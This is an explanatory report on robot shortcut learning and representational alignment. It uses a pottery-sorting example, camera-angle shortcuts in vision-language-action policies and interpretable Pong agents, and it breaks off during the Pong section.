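# Whether a Robot's Learned Features Match What People Consider Relevant, and What Follows for Trust and Safety

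## Learned features and what it means for a robot to use one

Many robots now learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. A sorting arm can learn from recordings of people sorting, and a car can learn to steer from recordings of human drivers. Such a robot may do its job well while responding to things the people around it would consider irrelevant, such as the camera angle or the colour of a tray. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and human–robot interaction study how closely a robot's learned features match the ones people consider relevant. This matters for trust and safety because people decide when to rely on a robot partly by guessing what it responds to, and a wrong guess often goes uncorrected until the surroundings change.

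### How a robot learns what to do

Training produces a policy, a function π that takes in a robot's observation (camera images, joint angles, perhaps a written instruction) and returns an action or probabilities over several actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main ways to learn a policy.

In imitation learning, a person shows the robot what to do. The plainest version is behaviour cloning. Someone collects demonstrations, which amount to a long list of situations $x_i$, each paired with the action $a_i$ that the demonstrator took. An engineer picks a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the network's action departs from the demonstrator's. An optimiser then adjusts θ to make the average loss small:

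$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(x_i),\,a_i\big)$$

The loss does not include the demonstrator's reasons for acting. Two networks that reproduce the same actions get the same loss, even if they respond to different things in the image.

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a reward, a number $r_t$ that measures how well the task is going at each moment. The robot tries actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where a $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The reward defines a good outcome but doesn't specify which properties of the scene the policy should respond to.

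A feature is a property of the situation, or an internal quantity tracking it, that can influence a policy's action. A representation is the whole set of features that a robot or a person extracts from what they observe. Engineers can write the features by hand. In an example from *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a robot carries a coffee mug, and its designer might list the efficiency of the movement, the angle of the mug and the distance from the user's belongings. Training then only has to determine how much weight each feature gets. Anyone can read such a list, but the designer has to think of everything that might matter, which Bobu and colleagues consider unrealistic. If the list omits the distance from the belongings, the robot has no way to keep the coffee away from them.

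A neural network learns its features instead of taking them from a designer's list. Each layer computes new quantities from the layer before it, and the optimiser adjusts all the layers together, so the features are whichever quantities lowered the loss on the training data. The designer shapes them by choosing the data, the architecture and the loss. Demonstrations contain much that is irrelevant to the task, as Gammelli and colleagues note. A network can easily pick up properties that merely accompany the right action.

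The same holds on a larger scale for a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, reserve the name for systems that generate the control commands themselves, excluding those that only choose among ready-made skills. RT-1, which they regard as the first VLA to unify a broad range of tasks, learned from 130,000 recorded episodes of 700 tasks. Its successor RT-2 started from a network already trained on images and text from the internet, and that design has since become standard. Part of such a VLA's representation is therefore learned before the network processes any robot data. The robot data often consists of movements that people produced by remote control, each paired with a command in words, and the network learns to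 imitate them through behaviour cloning (*Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### When the surroundings change

A policy's training score is evidence of how it will perform in situations like those it trained on. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use, and it can be as small as a new lamp. In *It's Not Just More Demos*, D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to pass a cube from one arm to another and to stack one cube on another. They then altered the lighting, the background, the surface under the cubes or the clutter beside them. None of these changes affected which action was correct. Average success across 22 altered conditions was 30% on passing, down from 96%, and 32% on stacking, down from 90%.

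Shift can also come from the robot's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) points out that the demonstrator's choices determine the situations in the training data, while the robot's choices determine the situations it meets in use. A small error takes the arm somewhere the demonstrator seldom went, where another error is more likely. New camera images help the robot respond to such deviations, but *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) cautions that this feedback does not ensure the demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation.

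Distribution shift is especially harmful when the policy has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right action in training but that the right action does not depend on. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that should respond to a cup but instead learns to infer the cup's position from a nearby bowl. The robot acts correctly as long as the bowl and cup keep the same arrangement, but its actions may be wrong once that arrangement changes.

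### Carried, readable, used

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm on a pottery line learned to discard cracked cups by behaviour cloning from 1,000 demonstrations, 500 with a cracked cup and 500 with a sound one. Because of how the workshop happened to store its stock, every cracked cup came on a blue tray and every sound cup on a white one. Someone who says the arm "goes by the crack" might mean any of three things.

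They might mean that the information is present in the input, because the crack shows up in the camera image. This is a very weak claim, and it remains weak when made about the network's internal activity instead of the image. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues this for networks that process language. Processing cannot add information about a sentence's grammar, and under a mild assumption these networks do not lose any, so their internal activity holds exactly as much of that information as the sentence does. By the same reasoning, the arm's network may well hold information about the crack, along with the colour of the tray and the grain of the table.

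People who say that a robot uses a feature, such as a crack, might mean that an investigator can read the feature out of the network, typically with a probe, a simple model trained to recover a property from internal activity. Whether this works depends on the format of the information as well as its content. In their review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe that the signal leaving the retina already carries an object's identity, but in a form that needs much more processing before a simple readout can recover it. Even a perfect readout does not establish that the network acts on what the probe recovers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which a network takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and computes three internal quantities: *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. Its output copies *i* + *j* + *k* and gives the other two a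 weight of zero. A probe can recover *i* + *j* perfectly from the quantity that holds it, but overwriting that quantity with any other number would leave the output unchanged.

Or they might mean that the crack changes what the arm does. Only this is a claim about behaviour, and it is what this report means by "using" a feature. A policy uses a feature if it acts differently when only that feature changes. Baker and colleagues also distinguish use from the other senses, noting that a state can hold relevant information in an easily readable format and still play no part in behaviour.

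A feature's correlation with the correct answer in the training data does not show that a network uses that feature either. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Given enough training data, the network gave the same answer when they recoloured a bar and changed nothing else. An explanation method that relies on correlation nonetheless gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

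### The swap test

That procedure generalises. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, who caught a VLA following the camera angle in place of its instructions, split a scene into task-relevant factors *u*, on which the correct action really depends, and all other factors *v*. A process *g* turns both into what the robot senses. The extent to which a policy uses *v* is then the average change in its action when *v* changes to some other value *v′* and *u* stays fixed:

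$$U_v(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, d\big(\pi(g(u,v)),\; \pi(g(u,v'))\big) \Big]$$

*d* is a distance between two actions, and the average is over situations and replacement values. For a choice between discarding and keeping, *d* is 1 if the action flips and 0 otherwise, so $U_v$ is the share of swaps that flip the action. For continuous movements, D'urso and colleagues put every dimension of the action on a common scale, measure how far the predicted movement shifts, and call the result action drift. Exchanging *u* and *v* gives the policy's use of the relevant factor.

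In the pottery example, at least three policies fit the 1,000 demonstrations perfectly. One discards every cup on a blue tray, another discards every cracked cup, and another discards any cup that is cracked or on a blue tray. Suppose the workshop reorganises so that tray colour is no longer related to cracks, and the next 200 cups include 50 of each combination of tray colour and condition. The policy that uses only tray colour discards all 100 cups on blue trays, 50 of them sound, and keeps 50 cracked cups on white trays, so it is right half the time, no better than chance.

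| The arm discards a cup if | Score in training | Score after the change | Use of the tray | Use of the crack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tray is blue | 100% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| the cup is cracked | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| either is true | 100% | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Watching the arm make another thousand correct decisions in the old workshop would not show which of the table's three policies it is using, because all three would make the same decisions there. Swapping the trays in two tests can distinguish them. The first test uses a sound cup on a blue tray. If the arm leaves the cup on the line, it is relying on the crack. If the arm discards the cup, a second test with a cracked cup on a white tray shows whether the crack affects its decision at all.

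The measure takes the size of each change before averaging, because changes in opposite directions could otherwise cancel. For example, a policy that discarded cracked cups on white trays and intact cups on blue ones would respond to every tray swap, yet its average tendency to discard would be the same for both colours. Some policies also choose their actions partly at random, so the action can differ between two queries even when the scene is the same. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) therefore uses the same random draw for both queries in each pair.

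Their experiment also shows a limit of the measure, because a feature can change the action without steering it correctly. A simulated arm had to return a block to the tray it came from. Both trays were now empty, so the robot could tell them apart only by memory. Zhang and colleagues swapped the memory and kept the present scene identical. The action changed in all 64 pairs, but in only 20 did the arm reliably pick the correct tray under both memories. By the definition above, this robot uses its memory, though badly.

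### Features that never come apart

In the old workshop, the tray was blue exactly when the cup was cracked, so for any rule based on cracks, there is a rule based on trays that gives the same action every time. No observation within the training situations can therefore establish which feature the policy uses. More demonstrations from the same workshop would not help, and neither would a test on cups set aside from training, since those came on matching trays too.

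D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that score equally well on held-out data. They attribute the problem to a lack of positivity, the statistical term for when some combinations of factors never occur in the data. They also found that training runs identical except for the random seed can learn different shortcuts. The policy a robot uses on the pottery may therefore depend on a choice nobody thought about, such as the seed.

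When two features predict the label equally well, which one a network learns is probably not random. In the experiments of *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), image networks trained on two perfectly predictive features mostly came to represent only one of them, colour rather than shape and shape rather than texture. The experiments measured what a probe could read out, which doesn't establish what the networks used. Still, they give little reason to expect a network to learn a hairline crack over a bright blue tray when both are equally predictive.

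To tell which feature a policy relies on, researchers can create the combination of features missing from its training data, by hand, in simulation or by editing the image. The policy then faces a situation unlike any in its training, where relying on one feature rather than the other has consequences. Some factors can't be changed separately in this way. Goyal and colleagues note that their definition assumes one can alter a concept while leaving all the others alone. Nobody can make a cup heavier without changing its size, shape or material.

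### Whose expectations

An arm that sorts cups by their trays instead of their cracks makes no mistakes as long as the trays stay the same. Whether this is a problem depends on what people expect of the arm. Bobu and colleagues propose a formal measure of how well a robot's representation matches a human's, and anyone applying it has to decide which human to use. The user, who relies on the sorted cups, probably assumes that the arm looks for cracks and may order new trays without realizing that this could cause errors. A supervisor who oversees several arms and decides when to step in would watch most closely when the cracks are faint, and would pay less attention when the trays change, even though errors are more likely then. A bystander crossing the workshop has had no briefing and cares mainly whether the arm responds to a person in its path, which the demonstrations may not include.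 The engineer is the only one who could have noticed the pattern of trays in the data, but is also the most likely to have seen a report of 100% accuracy, which gives little reason to look for a problem.

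## What people count as relevant and how a robot's features can differ

The people around the sorting arm want different things from it, and a single person can consider a feature relevant for more than one reason.

### Three senses of "relevant"

A feature can be relevant because the right action depends on it. For the pottery arm, the right action depends on the crack but not the tray, whatever anyone in the workshop believes.

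A feature can also be relevant because somebody cares about it, even if the robot could finish the job without it. In *Aligning Robot and Human Representations*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, Bobu describes an assistive robot that moved a cup to within inches of her face. The movement was "technically collision-free", but the robot had no understanding of personal space. A count of successful deliveries would not show this problem. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues more generally that alignment concerns whether a stakeholder thinks a robot should do something, rather than whether it could.

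A feature may also count as relevant because people notice it. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026), participants steered through mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers used a model of efficient planning to identify the few relevant obstacles, those worth keeping in mind for a good route. Participants reported more awareness of these obstacles, but their awareness also tended to spill over to the closest neighbours of obstacles they noticed, including irrelevant ones.

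People can also fail to attend to something they care about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine someone teaching a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup passes her laptop at varying distances, even though she wants it kept well away. To a learning algorithm this looks the same as not minding about the laptop. Their model of a demonstrator shows why. The probability of a movement τ is proportional to

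$$\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the value of feature *i* over the movement, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently she attends to it while demonstrating. Only the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ affects the probability. If that product is near zero, she may be indifferent to the laptop or may just have been busy with the cup, and more demonstrations of the same sort would not settle which.

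### A score for the match

Bobu and colleagues quantify the comparison between robot and person. The two sense the world's state **s** differently. The robot gets observations $\mathbf{o}_R$ from its cameras and joint sensors, and the person gets $\mathbf{o}_H$ from her eyes and ears. Each reduces these to a representation, $\phi_R(\mathbf{o}_R)$ for the robot and $\phi_H(\mathbf{o}_H)$ for the person. The human representation contains whatever the person relies on to do the task or to judge how well someone else has done it, so it comes closest to the features she cares about. Citing psychology, they also assume that people often ignore what is irrelevant to their task, though the maze results suggest that this is only roughly true.

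They want four things from a robot's representation. It should capture everything about the task that matters to the person, leave out what doesn't, take little human time and effort to teach, and be open to explanation. Their score is

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{\mathbf{s}} \big\lVert F^\top \phi_R(\mathbf{o}_R) - \phi_H(\mathbf{o}_H)\big\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \lambda\,\dim(\Phi_R)$$

The matrix *F* estimates each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's features. The double bars give the squared distance between that estimate and the person's actual features, and the sum runs over states. The minimum means that the score uses the *F* that makes this total as small as possible. The last term subtracts a penalty λ, set by the designer, for each of the $\dim(\Phi_R)$ features in the robot's representation. The score is at most zero.

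The error term rewards completeness, and the penalty for each feature discourages irrelevant ones. The restriction to linear conversions accounts for ease of teaching, since a simple conversion takes few labelled examples to fit. Without that restriction, raw camera images would have no recovery error wherever they show what the person cares about, even though getting from thousands of pixels to "cracked" takes a complicated function and a lot of data. The formula has no separate term for explanation, but Bobu and colleagues argue that a good conversion makes it possible with almost no extra work, because the robot can show people examples labelled in their own terms.

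For a worked case, take four cups from the pottery, one for each combination of crack and tray. The person has a single feature, which is 1 for a cracked cup and 0 for a sound one. The robot also has a single feature, which is 1 for a blue tray and 0 for a white one. *F* is then just a number *f*, and the robot's estimate is *f* for any cup on a blue tray and 0 for any cup on a white tray. The squared errors for cracked on blue, sound on white, cracked on white and sound on blue add up to

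$$(f-1)^2 + 0 + 1 + f^2$$

This is smallest at *f* = ½, where it equals 1.5. With λ set to 0.1, the robot scores −1.6. A robot that represents the crack itself has no error and scores −0.1. A robot that represents both can give the tray a weight of zero, so it has no error either, but its score includes a penalty for two features.

| Robot's features | Score on all four cups | Score on cracked/blue and sound/white only |
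|---|---|---|
| tray | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| crack | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| tray and crack | −0.2 | −0.2 |

### How a shortcut gets full marks

The right-hand column contains the only two combinations that occurred in the old workshop. On those cups the tray and the crack have identical values, so *f* = 1 leaves no error, and the robot that represents only the tray gets the best possible score, better even than the robot that represents both. The formula sums over every possible state, and on that full sum the tray robot always loses. But in practice somebody has to choose which states to include, and a sample from the old workshop is missing the same combinations as the training data.

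Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, survey comparisons of this sort across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, including those between monkeys and people and between two neural networks. They find that most such studies involve five choices: the data, the two systems, the measurements of each system, the method for turning measurements into comparable representations, and the function that scores the match. They warn that if the data are too narrow, researchers can overestimate how alike two systems are. For example, shape and texture go together in natural photographs, so these photographs may hide how far people and image networks rely on different ones. The data can also change what a feature appears to be. Some neurons in the language model BERT appeared to encode song titles on one dataset and dates of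 historical events on another.

Sucholutsky and colleagues recommend mixing natural data with controlled examples that break such links. Some researchers go further and synthesise "controversial stimuli", inputs chosen to make two systems' representations differ as much as possible. For the pottery arm, a cracked cup on a white tray could serve as such a stimulus.

How well two systems appear to match also depends on the scoring function. Suppose one system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the reverse. Fitting *F* amounts to linear regression, which would rate the two as identical because it can recover either signal from either system. Representational similarity analysis, a common alternative, compares which inputs each system treats as alike and would rate the two as very different. Sucholutsky and colleagues recommend trying several measures.

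Bobu and colleagues' score also doesn't depend on the policy. The robot with both features in the table gets −0.2 whether it discards cups based on the crack or the tray. So the score reflects what an investigator could read out of the robot, which can differ from what the robot uses, as the three-number network showed.

The penalty for surplus features can be tiny. When Bobu and colleagues recalculated the results of earlier experiments with their formula, they set λ to 0.0001. With that setting, the pottery arm's penalty would rise by 0.0001 if it represented the tray as well as the crack, and by 1.5 if it represented the tray instead of the crack. The error term does separate good representations from bad ones. In one of the earlier experiments, features that people had taught one at a time produced a third as much error as raw observations, although this advantage disappeared when the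 taught features were noisy.

### Four kinds of mismatch

A robot may lack a feature that matters to people. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her. The robot has a feature for distance to the table but none for distance to people. Her push also changes the arm's distance to the table, so the robot wrongly learns to move closer to the table. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes a warning sign. If a person's correction looks unlikely under every objective the robot can represent, something is probably missing from the representation.

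The sign isn't reliable, because a wrong feature may explain the correction. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, call this feature confusion and expect it especially in highly expressive representations, which can fit almost any single correction. They also point out that a robot may have learned the right feature badly, in which case it needs more data on that feature, not a new one. A missing feature is a fault if the right action depends on it or if someone cares about it, but not if people merely notice it, as with the irrelevant obstacles in the mazes.

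A robot may use an irrelevant feature as well as the relevant one, like the arm that discards any cup that is cracked or on a blue tray. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should keep coffee away from electronics but also tracks a wooden bowl. Its experiments suggest that one surplus feature may do little harm, but that the harm grows as such features accumulate. In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and its route was scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A method that could add features but never remove any still scored 0.95 when a surplus feature was the only flaw. Over a longer series of corrections on a simulated arm, however, methods of this kind got worse, partly because they accumulated irrelevant features.

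A shortcut may replace the relevant feature altogether, as with the arm that looks only at trays. This is always a fault, though it can stay hidden for a long time. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* lists correct behaviour "for the wrong internal reasons" as a form of misalignment, even when nothing has gone wrong yet.

Some shortcuts are features that are defined too narrowly. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", she probably means electronics in general. A feature for distance to the laptop works only until someone puts a phone on the table. This flaw hurt performance in the grid experiments, where the method that could only add features scored 0.59 when the only problem was a feature that needed broadening.

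Finally, a robot may track the same thing as people do, but through a sense they lack. A car's radar measures how fast the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing, using the change in frequency of the returning echo. People have to judge closing speed by eye, for instance from how quickly the vehicle ahead grows in their view. The right moment to brake depends on closing speed in either case, so using the radar reading is not a fault, even though people can't sense it themselves.

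Bobu and colleagues' score can still penalise a robot whose features contain all the relevant information. Suppose a driver thinks in seconds until impact, while the car represents distance and closing speed. Seconds until impact is distance divided by speed, which no weighted sum of the two can reproduce. Take gaps of 20, 40 and 40 metres closing at 10, 10 and 20 metres per second, which leave 2, 4 and 2 seconds until impact. The best linear conversion gives 1.2, 4.0 and 2.4 seconds, a total squared error of 0.8. The car has all the information it needs to brake exactly when the driver would, yet it has a recovery error, whereas the arm that sorted by trays had none in the old workshop.

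A robot may also sense something useful that people miss. Bobu and colleagues mention a tool that the robot can see and the person cannot, and suggest that the robot should teach the person about it. But their formula takes the human representation as the standard, so it would penalize the robot for that feature as if it were irrelevant.

### When people disagree, or misreport what they use

All of this assumes there is a human representation to compare the robot's with, but people disagree about what matters. Bobu and Peng contrast someone who wants coffee as fast as possible, even if the robot makes a mess, with someone who would rather it didn't spill any. People also use identical information differently. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants choose between homes to rent, each described by nine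 attributes such as size and kitchen quality. About half relied on a single attribute.

How much this matters depends on the sense of "relevant". Two inspectors who disagree about whether a hairline mark makes a cup leak can fill the cup with water, but if they disagree about how close a robot should come to someone's face, there may be no answer that is right for everybody. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could align with each person separately, with the union of everyone's features, or with the union first and then with each individual. Their own formula penalises the union. If one customer minds cracks and another minds uneven glaze, a robot that tracks both has a surplus feature for each customer. Sucholutsky and colleagues add that the choice of which people to align with can introduce biases, and that researchers may make this choice without realising it.

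The other difficulty is that people may not know which features they use. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued influentially that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and make up explanations afterwards. Morris and colleagues tested this by asking participants, after 100 choices, how much weight they had given to each attribute, and comparing the answers with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that they weren't just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. They were much worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes.

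These results are encouraging, but the participants were given a list of attributes when choosing between options. People watching a robot carry a cup have no such list, and without one, people can overlook an influence completely. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* cites the finding that people's liking for things depends on how familiar they are, although people typically do not report this influence. According to Bobu and Peng, people are also notoriously imprecise when they have to put a number on a feature.

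People's demonstrations seem to teach a robot more when it names the feature it is uncertain about. Merker and colleagues had 12 people guide a real robot arm as it carried a mug. When the robot named the feature, such as distance to the laptop, the new demonstrations raised the quality of what it learned by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Demonstrations lowered the quality by 0.018 when people had no guidance and by 0.016 when they first watched the robot's own attempt. The effects are small, and in this study the robot always named the right feature, which it might not do outside the laboratory.

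Misreporting may be less of a problem for trust than it seems, because people's expectations of a robot come from what they believe is relevant. A supervisor might detect cracked cups by the dull sound they make when she taps them, but believe that she goes by sight. She would then expect the arm to look for cracks. An arm that copied her real method would match the features she uses, but it could still surprise her by missing cracks in a noisy room.

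## How a robot can perform well on features nobody chose

The pottery arm learned to go by the trays because of how the workshop happened to store things, though nobody there wanted it to. Similar coincidences are common in robot data, and robots learn to act on them because training rewards using any feature that predicts the right action.

### Why training favours whatever predicts

If tray colour correlates with the correct action in the training data, behaviour cloning increases a parameter that responds to tray colour, because doing so lowers the loss. Reinforcement learning can likewise use any feature that helps the robot choose actions with high reward.

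Predictive features don't all get the same push, however. Xing and colleagues show this with a very simple policy, a weighted sum of one task-relevant factor *u* and one irrelevant factor *v*:

$$\pi(u,v) = \omega_1 u + \omega_2 v + b$$

Suppose both weights start at zero and the loss is the squared error. The first training step then changes $\omega_1$ in proportion to $\mathrm{Cov}(y,u)$ and $\omega_2$ in proportion to $\mathrm{Cov}(y,v)$, where *y* is the correct action. The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly two quantities vary together, and it grows with the size of their variations. The weight on a faint feature therefore changes less than the weight on a vivid one, even if both features predict the action perfectly.

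In the pottery example, let *y* be 1 for "discard" and 0 for "keep". Suppose a crack changes the image by 0.1 on some scale, and a blue tray changes it by 1. In the old workshop, the covariances with *y* are 0.025 for the crack and 0.25 for the tray. Training raises the two weights in this one-to-ten ratio until the error reaches zero, at about 0.099 and 0.99. Because the tray also changes the image ten times as much as the crack, it contributes 99% of the difference in output between discarding and keeping. Moving a cracked cup to a white tray would then lower the output from 1 to about 0.01.

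Real policies are far more complicated than a weighted sum, and Xing and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis. It fits the finding that image networks trained on data with two perfectly predictive features mostly learned to represent one of them.

### Why robot data contain so many shortcuts

Many VLAs learn from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recorded episodes that many groups collected separately. Xing and colleagues analysed 27 of its sub-datasets, which several well-known policies train on. A lab can't easily vary its room or camera position between recordings, and most of the sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks. Of the 182,158 tasks in the pool, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset.

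Xing and colleagues ran the opening frame of each episode through pretrained vision networks and measured how widely the outputs spread out. The sub-datasets were far less varied than ordinary image collections. Even DROID, a recent robot dataset designed to be varied, was less varied than those collections by several orders of magnitude. The sub-datasets also barely overlapped, so a single frame is usually enough to identify which one it came from.

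Some sub-datasets have the same problem internally. In one from a Berkeley laboratory, people moved background objects over time while the tasks also changed, so the background correlates with the task. In another, from Carnegie Mellon, different tasks take place in different scenes. A third forms clusters only because the lighting changed occasionally, which is harmless because the lighting is unrelated to the task.

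Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on the pool in a simulator that recreates scenes from two of the sub-datasets. They instructed the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the two, but all three consistently picked up a can of Coke, a task found only in the other. The covariance argument may explain why the instruction had so little effect. Instructions from different labs resemble each other more than images from different labs do, so the images would influence the policies more early in training. But Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't identify which features the policies trained on the full pool rely on.

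### A dependence that variety dilutes but does not remove

We can calculate the effect of pooling exactly in a simple case. Suppose two labs contribute equal numbers of demonstrations. The task-relevant factor *u* is the instruction, and the irrelevant factor *v* is the camera angle. Within each lab, *u* and *v* vary independently, and the labs share no instructions or angles.

Entropy, written *H*, measures in bits how uncertain a quantity is. It is 0 for something fixed, 1 for a fair coin toss and 2 for four equally likely options. Mutual information, *I*(*u*,*v*), is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. To specify an instruction from the pool, one has to say which lab it came from, which takes one bit, and then which of that lab's instructions it is. This gives

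$$H(u) = 1 + \frac{H(u_1)+H(u_2)}{2}$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the instructions in each lab. The same reasoning gives $H(v)$ for the angles. Knowing the angle identifies the lab, but says nothing about which of the lab's instructions applies, so the mutual information is exactly one bit. Xing and colleagues divide it by the average of the two entropies to get a normalised value between 0 and 1:

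$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$$

*C* is the total variety within the labs. If each lab has one instruction and one angle, *C* is 0 and the normalised value is 1, which means the angle completely determines the instruction. If each lab has four equally likely instructions and four equally likely angles, *C* is 8 bits and the normalised value falls to 1/3.

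The dependence is one bit in both cases, but the policy now needs more information. Identifying one of the pool's eight instructions takes three bits. The angle still supplies one bit by ruling out the other lab's four instructions, and the policy has to get the other two from the instruction. Variety within the labs makes the shortcut insufficient, but the angle still indicates the lab as well as it did before.

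Removing the dependence takes overlap between the labs. For two labs with equal shares, the joint probability of an instruction and an angle differs from what it would be under independence by

$$p(u,v) - p(u)\,p(v) = \tfrac14\,\big[p_1(u)-p_2(u)\big]\big[p_1(v)-p_2(v)\big]$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities within each lab. This is zero for every combination only if the labs use the same instructions in the same proportions, or the same angles in the same proportions. Matching one of the two is enough.

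Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound on the normalised value for labs that partly overlap. The bound is too optimistic because it falls to zero as soon as the labs share every instruction and every angle, whatever the proportions. Suppose both labs use the same two instructions and the same two angles, but one lab uses the first of each 90% of the time and the other 10%. The bound is then zero, but in the pooled data the angle still carries 0.32 bits of information about the instruction. Xing and colleagues assume in their proof that, on shared values, factors that are independent in each lab are also independent in the pool, but pooling can make them dependent.

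### A robot that followed the camera

To test the argument, Xing and colleagues planted a shortcut in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. They used ten tasks in which the robot puts a bowl on a red plate. The bowl starts in a different place in each task, such as a drawer or a shelf, and the written instruction names the place. They could set the camera at any angle from −10° to 90°, which doesn't affect the correct movement. They took 50 recorded movements per task and viewed each from four random angles, making 200 demonstrations per task.

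They then built training sets from two groups of tasks, each with its own range of viewing angles, and tested the policies on tasks from one group seen from the other group's angles. Besides the success rate, they measured how much the robot followed the shortcut. People watched every video and scored it 1 if the robot clearly did the task that went with the angle in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the task in the instruction, even unsuccessfully.

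The experiment tested three policies: Diffusion Policy, which receives only images; MiniVLA, a small VLA with under a billion parameters; and π0, a strong VLA pretrained on large robot datasets. With little variety within the groups or a large gap between them, all three relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded on the new combinations. As the researchers widened the ranges of angles or moved them closer together, the success rates rose above zero. More starting positions per group helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, probably because it receives no instruction. The policies stopped following the angle before they could do the right task. Xing and colleagues chose angles on either side of the point where behaviour flipped, so the results show which way each change pushes a policy but provide little evidence of how often shortcuts arise in ordinary data.

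Adding viewpoints can make performance worse. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, MiniVLA's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. The viewpoint carried one bit of information about the task when five tasks shared each one, but 3.3 bits once each viewpoint identified a single task.

The same thing happened on a real arm. Xing and colleagues trained π0 further on 20 demonstrations of "place tissue bag into the plate", all filmed from the left, and 20 of "place snack bag into the plate", all filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. They then tested each instruction with the other camera. The policy tended to do the task it had seen from that camera instead of the one in the instruction. Its shortcut score was 0.6, and it succeeded in 20% of trials. Here *C* was 0, so the camera and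 the instruction predicted the demonstrations equally well. π0's earlier general training did not prevent it from learning the shortcut from 40 demonstrations.

The researchers next added demonstrations of a third task, placing paper in a basket, filmed from both sides. The shortcut score fell to 0 and the success rate rose to 75%. The camera position still carried two thirds of a bit of information about the task, assuming the three tasks had equal shares of the demonstrations. But a policy that relied on the camera position alone would now get some training examples wrong, so using the instruction reduced the training loss. These figures come from only ten trials per condition, though the difference is large.

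### Pong without the ball

Xing and colleagues knew which shortcut to look for in these tests because they had planted it. Old video games let researchers look for shortcuts that nobody planted. *JAXtari* (2026), a rewrite of the classic Atari games for fast experiments, points out that professional developers designed these games for human players, so the games are free of the biases that researchers bring to test environments they build themselves.

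In Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train two kinds of agent on the game, each for 20 million frames. One kind, an ordinary deep network that works directly from the last four screen images, won by 16.4 points on average. The reference score for a human player is a win by 14.6 points, and random play loses by 20.7.

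The other kind of agent, which Delfosse and colleagues call Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, decides in stages that a person can read. The first stage is a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour. Fixed functions turn the list into relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small neural network learns to choose actions from the relations, and an algorithm then converts it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. On Pong the SCoBots won by 17.2 points.

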